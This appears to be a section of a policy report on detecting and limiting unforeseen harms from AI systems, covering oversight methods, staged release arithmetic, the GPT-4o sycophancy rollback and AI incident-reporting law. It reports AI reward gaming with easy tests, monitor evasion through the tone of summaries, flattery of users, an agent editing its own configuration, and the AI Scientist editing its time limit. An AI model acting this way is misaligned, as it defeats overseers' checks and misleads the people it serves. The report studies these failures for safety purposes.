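Nobody has yet found a reliable way to elicit this latent knowledge. Suppose the AI system that designed the additive predicts that bullhead eggs will fail. Its developers train it to answer questions about rivers by rewarding answers that match those of experts. The system could earn the full reward by reporting its own predictions or by working out what an expert would say. Both methods give the same answers wherever the experts are right. On the bullheads, the first would give a warning and the second an all-clear, but the developers have no correct answer to train on.

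Researchers have tried to get around this by searching inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as a signal for truth should. According to Shah and colleagues, later work showed that arbitrary features also pass this test, and that in practice the search finds whatever feature stands out most in the data. Other researchers have trained detectors on questions with known answers. These detectors work well on similar questions but may not work on questions too hard for people to answer.

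In the discussion of Wentworth's essay on oversight, Ramana Kumar explains why a system might design a working fusion generator and still not report its dangers. Developers can measure whether a generator produces power and train the system on the result, but they have no comparable way to measure whether people will be happy with the consequences.

Shah and colleagues accept that informed oversight does not cover harm that a system causes as "an accidental side effect that it did not know about". They imagine an AI that designs a compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, which turns all the water it touches to ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. CFCs are a real example of such a compound, though they do their damage much more slowly.

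They class such cases as mistakes and leave them outside the main plan because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or deliberate deception to cause severe harm. But they name the development of harmful new technologies as one of the two most plausible exceptions, and the industrial cases suggest it deserves more attention than they give it.

Proposed safeguards against mistakes include making AI systems more capable, releasing them gradually, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, and using "shields", programs that check each action before the system carries it out. A shield has kept an AI that cools data centres within safe operating limits. Engineers could build it because they knew those limits, whereas no one could have set a limit for 6PPD-quinone before 2020.

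### Critics and debates

Overseers may not know what to ask, so developers can train another model to look for problems. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who used AI critics found more bugs in code than people working alone. In a *debate*, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges who is right. Even if the flaw is in a contract of several thousand pages, the person only has to judge the few lines that one of the debaters has singled out.

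Debate works only if it is harder to keep up a lie than to expose one. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many smaller claims so that neither side knows which one is false. Experiments so far have had mixed results. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly beat letting the judge answer alone. In one study, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent. Another study, in which non-programmers judged debates about code, had mostly negative results.

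An AI critic could still help identify side effects, because it can combine facts that nobody has put together. A critic with information on how related painkillers affect birds might well have raised the question of what diclofenac would do to vultures that ate treated cattle. The first system's overseers would then have foreseen a harm that the system had missed through lack of care.

The tyre additive's harm would have been harder to find through debate, because the published structure of its poisonous product was wrong. Two debaters who had read all the rubber chemistry would have argued about the wrong molecule, and neither would have had reason to correct the other, so finding the right one required an experiment.

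### Approving steps in advance

Trial and error can lead an AI system to strategies that no person would think of or understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way of training that takes away the reason to learn them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it:

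ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the step to be later, without seeing its result. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

One of their experiments had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, and later another for passing them. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

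| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct but very easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and so favours easy tests, while MONA compares only the first column, where easy tests have no advantage. In the real experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

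In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did not use nationality.

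In MONA, the approval must not depend on what actually happened. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, and it gives up good strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring would be more useful.

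Approval is even harder for agents designed to keep producing new behaviour. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) define such systems partly as ones where, however much an observer has learned by a given date, some later outputs will be harder to predict. They cite a report of an agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

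MONA could prevent some strange side effects, because an overseer is unlikely to approve a plan that makes no sense. But most of the industrial products made sense at the time. Even a careful overseer in 1994 would have approved an AI system's plan to give cattle diclofenac, because neither would have known that the drug poisons vultures. Ordinary training would have done no better, since nobody would have included vultures in the reward.

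### The methods compared

In this table, a foreseen harm is one that the system's own predictions include, whether or not it cares.

| Method | If the system foresees the harm | If it does not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Works if the harm affects an auxiliary goal | Fails: the harm adds nothing to the penalty | Fewer side effects in grid puzzles and SafeLife (Turner and colleagues); the failure follows from the formula |
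| Penalty from overseers' scores | Works if the overseers score the action differently from the default | Works only if the overseers notice what the system missed | Planted flaws fell from 55 to 5 per cent (Overman and Bayati), but the overseers could recognise them |
| Permission lists and undo checks | Stop unauthorised or irreversible actions, harmful or not | Do the same, but miss unknown effects of permitted actions | Higher task scores in eight of 18 cases (Kang and colleagues); no measure of harm prevented |
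| Eliciting latent knowledge | Would work if someone solved it | Fails: the system has nothing to report | No reliable method yet; Shah and colleagues state the limit |
| Critique and debate | Can expose a harm that the system conceals | Can work if the critic can infer the harm from known facts | Good results for bugs in code, mixed results for debate; neither tested physical side effects |
| Approval by foresight | Removes the reward for harmful plans that take several steps and that the overseer would not approve | Works only if the overseer foresees the harm or rejects the plan as too strange | Three simulated settings (Farquhar and colleagues), none with a harm unknown to both sides |

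## Monitoring AI after release so that unexpected harm is found and stopped sooner

None of the methods in the last section reliably prevents harms that neither an AI system nor its overseers foresaw, so people will discover some harms only after release. They can discover these harms sooner if they prepare, but some of the preparation has to happen before release. For example, people can't measure a river's earlier condition once AI agents may have changed it.

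Different preparations help with different parts of the delay. Most of the evidence for them comes from chemicals.

| Part of the delay | What could shorten it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to first signal | Measurements from before release; open-ended monitoring, which looks for any unexpected change | The ozone readings from Halley Bay; Jensen's unexplained peaks |
| First signal to attribution | An unexposed comparison group; logs of what the system did; outside investigators who can read them | Lead, where no unexposed group was left; PFAS, where outsiders lacked the companies' studies |
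| Attribution to control | Duties to report; a tested way to halt the system or restore the old version | OpenAI withdrew a faulty chatbot update within days; Minamata shows that being able to stop is not enough |
| Control to recovery | Exposing few people or places until slow harms have had time to show | Mainly arithmetic |

### Releasing to a few users first

Suppose a company is ready to release 10,000 AI agents that will each take 50 actions a day. One action in 10,000 causes a harm that takes 60 days to become visible. Investigators need 75 visible cases before they can trace the harm to the agents.

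If the company releases all the agents at once, they take 500,000 actions and cause 50 harms each day. For 60 days nobody sees anything wrong. Cases then appear at 50 a day, and the total reaches 75 after a day and a half, on about day 62. By then the agents have caused about 3,075 harms, 3,000 of which have not yet appeared.

If the company releases only 5 per cent of the agents, they cause 2.5 harms a day. After the same 60 days, it takes another 30 days to reach 75 visible cases. Attribution therefore comes on day 90, after 225 harms.

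With *r* harms a day, *d* days before each one shows and *k* cases needed,

day of attribution = *d* + *k*/*r*

harms by that day = *k* + *r* × *d*

A smaller release reduces *r* × *d*, the number of harms that have already happened but that nobody can see yet, but it does not reduce *k*, the number of cases needed as evidence.

| Share of agents released | Harms a day | Day of attribution | Harms by that day |
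|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 62 | 3,075 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 66 | 825 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 90 | 225 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 210 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1,560 | 78 |

Releasing the agents to 5 per cent of customers instead of all of them delays attribution by about four weeks and prevents 2,850 harms, which seems worthwhile. Cutting the release further, to 1 per cent, delays attribution by another 120 days and prevents only 120 more harms. Meanwhile, most customers go without the agents. If the agents turn out to be harmless, that loss is the only effect of the caution, as with a needless pause in the sale of a product.

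A small release also has little benefit when harm appears quickly. If each harm appeared after one day, a full release would cause 125 harms before attribution, and the 5 per cent release would cause about 78.

Very slow harms cause the opposite problem, because the company will stop waiting before they appear. Suppose the harm takes 120 days to show, and on day 90 the company, having seen nothing, releases the remaining agents. Cases from the first group begin to appear on day 120 and reach 75 on day 150, by which time the agents have caused 3,225 harms. A full release from the start would have caused 6,075, so the first group still gives a useful warning if someone keeps tracking it separately. But if the harm were a cancer that took 15 years to appear, the same 90-day head start would reduce the total only from about 274,000 to 271,000.

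Staged release is already an accepted practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, lists it as an example of a safety measure. Developers can start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, and withhold the model's files from public download.

### What a small release can miss

Seeing no harm in a small release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In 90 days, 500 agents take 2.25 million actions, but only the 750,000 from the first 30 days are old enough for any harm to have appeared. If nobody has seen a case among those, the 3/*n* rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 250,000. After full release, that rate would mean two harms a day, or about 730 a year.

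Rarer harms will usually not occur even once in 750,000 actions. If one action in ten million causes the harm, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 7 per cent. A full release would cause about 18 such harms a year, so it would take more than four years to produce 75 visible cases.

The first users may also differ from later ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first month. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then used in the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

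The company can reduce this problem by choosing its first customers at random. It can then also estimate the agents' effects by comparing these customers with those still waiting for the agents.

Suppose the harm also has ordinary causes, which produce five cases a day among the first 5 per cent of customers. In the 30 days when harms from the agents are visible, these customers have 150 ordinary cases and 75 caused by the agents, or 225 in total. The other 95 per cent, who are 19 times as numerous, have about 2,850 cases in the same month, so investigators would expect about 150 in the first group, give or take 25, rather than 225. After a full release, they could compare only with earlier months, and an unusual summer or a change in the economy might explain the rise.

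Comparing customers who have an AI system with customers who don't works only if the harm stays with the customers who have it. If half the factories on a river use the system to treat their cooling water, fish downstream of the other factories are exposed to the same discharge. The company would do better to release the system one river basin at a time and leave similar basins without it for comparison. A gas like a CFC mixes through the whole atmosphere, so no choice of which customers get the system would leave anyone unexposed.

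### The over-agreeable chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Some expert testers feel that the model is "slightly off" |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
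| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that something is wrong and change the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

It took three days to recognise the problem with OpenAI's ChatGPT update and about five to reverse it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI acted voluntarily, so the rollback was not control in the strict sense, but it ended the exposure.

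OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. Their approval was no reassurance, because the fault was that the model's answers were geared to winning approval. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the flattery would have been hard to predict from those tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Chemical regulators have a similar difficulty with mixtures.

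OpenAI has since promised to test models for flattery, to let some users opt in to trying them early, and to block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. The last promise is the most relevant to unmodelled pathways, because a tester can notice something that nobody thought to measure. It is also the easiest to break, because someone can always cite the good metrics as a reason to launch.

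This is one incident, described by the company responsible, and the conditions for detecting it quickly were about as good as they can be. The fault appeared in on-screen text, where a huge number of people could see it within hours. OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and still had the old version. People trying to detect a slow physical harm have neither advantage.

Even this update's quick reversal addressed only the problems people could see quickly. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People could notice the flattery within a weekend, but that was too little time to learn whether months of it would make them lonelier or more dependent. The rollback also could not undo what people had already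 done on the model's advice.

### Knowing when to stop

Passi and Singh studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They also think that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Both problems make it harder to catch rare harms, which a small release tends to miss.

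When physical harm develops slowly, each action that contributes to it may look reasonable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns in data collected over days or weeks. Only systemic oversight has much chance of catching a poison that builds up gradually, but for many of the industrial harms in this report, weeks of data would have been far too little.

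Investigators can trace a harm back to an AI system only if the records still exist. The European code warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer hears of an incident, and asks developers to collect it in advance. Companies that sign the code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, a sensible period for a software failure. But the shortest detection lag among the nine industrial cases was ten years, so a company that kept its ordinary logs for only five would have deleted the earliest ones before anyone found the cause.

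Keeping every log for decades would be expensive and bad for privacy. A company could instead keep a short permanent record of the system's physical actions, such as which substances it ordered, which formulas it proposed and where they went. This record would also help with a recall.

Rolling back a faulty AI system hastily can destroy evidence. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers serious incidents, forbids companies to alter the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. A company that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version can stop using it at once and still let others examine it.

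### When AI designs or makes substances

AI can propose chemicals much faster than anyone can test them. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a program that designs medicines seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic. The researchers made none of them and published the result as a warning about misuse, but such a program would propose solvents or tyre preservatives just as quickly.

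Automated laboratories speed up the next step. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and interpreting the results. Other chemists soon disputed whether any of the 41 was new, partly because they thought the software had misread the X-ray measurements used to identify the materials. Misidentifying a material is also a safety problem, because toxicologists may then test the wrong substance, as they would have with the tyre poison.

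AI agents that do the analysis can go wrong in less visible ways. Passi and Singh describe agents that appeared to complete a laboratory task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They also describe an early test of "The AI Scientist", a system from Sakana AI that automates computer-based research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If the limit were on temperature or the amount of a reagent, the same behaviour could do physical damage.

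Even before AI began to help design chemicals, scientists had checked the environment for only a small fraction of those registered. Faster design will widen this gap unless testing also speeds up, and some tests cannot be sped up much. For example, a researcher testing whether a substance harms an animal's offspring has to wait for the animal to reproduce.

The number of substances that companies sell in large amounts matters more than the number proposed. Coria and colleagues suggest that regulators use patents and production volumes to spot classes of chemicals that are growing quickly, and examine them while use is still small. They also want regular measurements of chemicals in air, water, soil and people. Both measures would work equally well whether a person or an AI system designed the substance, and neither requires guessing the pathway first.

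### Using AI to find the harm

AI can also make testing faster. In 2018 the toxicologist Thomas Luechtefeld and his colleagues reported a program that uses test results on similar chemicals to predict whether a chemical is hazardous. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hazardous and on harmless chemicals, was between 80 and 95 per cent for nine kinds of hazard. Other researchers disputed the method, and a program can seem more accurate than it is when the chemicals it is tested on closely resemble those it was trained on.

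Even an imperfect predictor could save a lot of work. Suppose 40 of 2,000 new chemicals have a certain hazard, and a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the hazardous and the harmless ones. It flags 36 of the 40, along with 196 harmless chemicals. Toxicologists can then find those 36 by testing 232 chemicals instead of 2,000, though they miss the other four. Coria and colleagues recommend using prediction this way, as a first screen to help independent researchers decide where to look.

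The nine kinds of hazard were specified in advance, however. A program that predicts skin irritation or harm to water fleas cannot predict harm to vultures unless someone has asked about birds and supplied data on them. For 6PPD, it would have had to predict the reaction with ozone before it could assess the chemical that the reaction produces. A program trained on the results of existing test methods will also tend to miss whatever those methods miss.

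AI may be more useful once somebody has noticed a harm. Software that suggested a likely structure for each chemical signal could have given the team that soaked tyre tread in water a short list to test. It could also have looked for known tyre ingredients that might turn into the unknown compounds outdoors. Laboratories that store their complete measurements can search them again later for a newly discovered poison, much as Jensen used old eagle feathers. These methods would probably shorten the time from first signal to attribution, but they would do less to shorten the years before anyone notices the harm.

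### Who has to report what

Several reporting rules now apply to AI, but only some would capture a harm that nobody had listed. The last column shows how each rule would apply if an AI system killed a river's fish in a way nobody had foreseen.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed | Would it cover the fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Main obligations postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, if the system counts as high-risk and the damage as serious |
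| EU, the most advanced general-purpose models | In force | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes, if the damage counts as serious |
| California | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |

The European rules define a serious incident mainly by its result. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition includes serious harm to property or the environment that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The harm doesn't have to come through a listed pathway. But DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, so a company could dispute how many fish must die before the harm counts as serious.

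The first European rule will do little for now. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that in July the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The law that postponed them also moved most AI in machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime to the rules for machines, and it narrowed the high-risk category. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that only optimises performance or automates a process does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. So an AI system that doses cooling water could well fall outside the category, even if it killed all the bullheads in the river.

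The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August. Companies that sign the code must report the damage, analyse its root cause and describe any related pattern, including near misses. They should also look for problems through user feedback, anonymous reports, social media and work with independent researchers. Of the current rules, this open-ended monitoring comes closest to a search for unmodelled pathways. But it covers only a handful of developers, and the code is voluntary.

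The American laws are narrower. New York's law defines a "critical safety incident" by a list that includes the theft or alteration of model files that leads to death or injury, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as a cyberattack by an AI system without human oversight. California's law also uses a list, and neither state's list includes fish deaths.

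In California, both companies and members of the public can report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A river warden could send in a suspicion. But CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with parts blacked out. An outside scientist trying to explain a fish kill might never learn that a company had reported something similar.

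Outside investigators have somewhat better access in Europe. Under the code, developers must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning where it exists and a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Models that resemble ones already judged safe are exempt. For some AI systems, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can now enter business premises, copy records, order a company to preserve data and appoint outside experts. Similar powers might have brought 3M's monkey studies to light sooner. The AI Office's powers do not cover AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices.

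Gardhouse and colleagues object that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that occasional checks are a poor way to supervise agents that keep adapting. The industrial record suggests that all these deadlines also start late. A company has 15 days after it learns of an incident or of its model's part in it. Suppose an AI system had chosen the limescale additive in year 0 of the invented case. In a note in year 9, the warden blamed a hard winter, so the company would have had nothing to report. Its duty to report would have begun in year 17, when the university team published its finding and the detection lag was already over.
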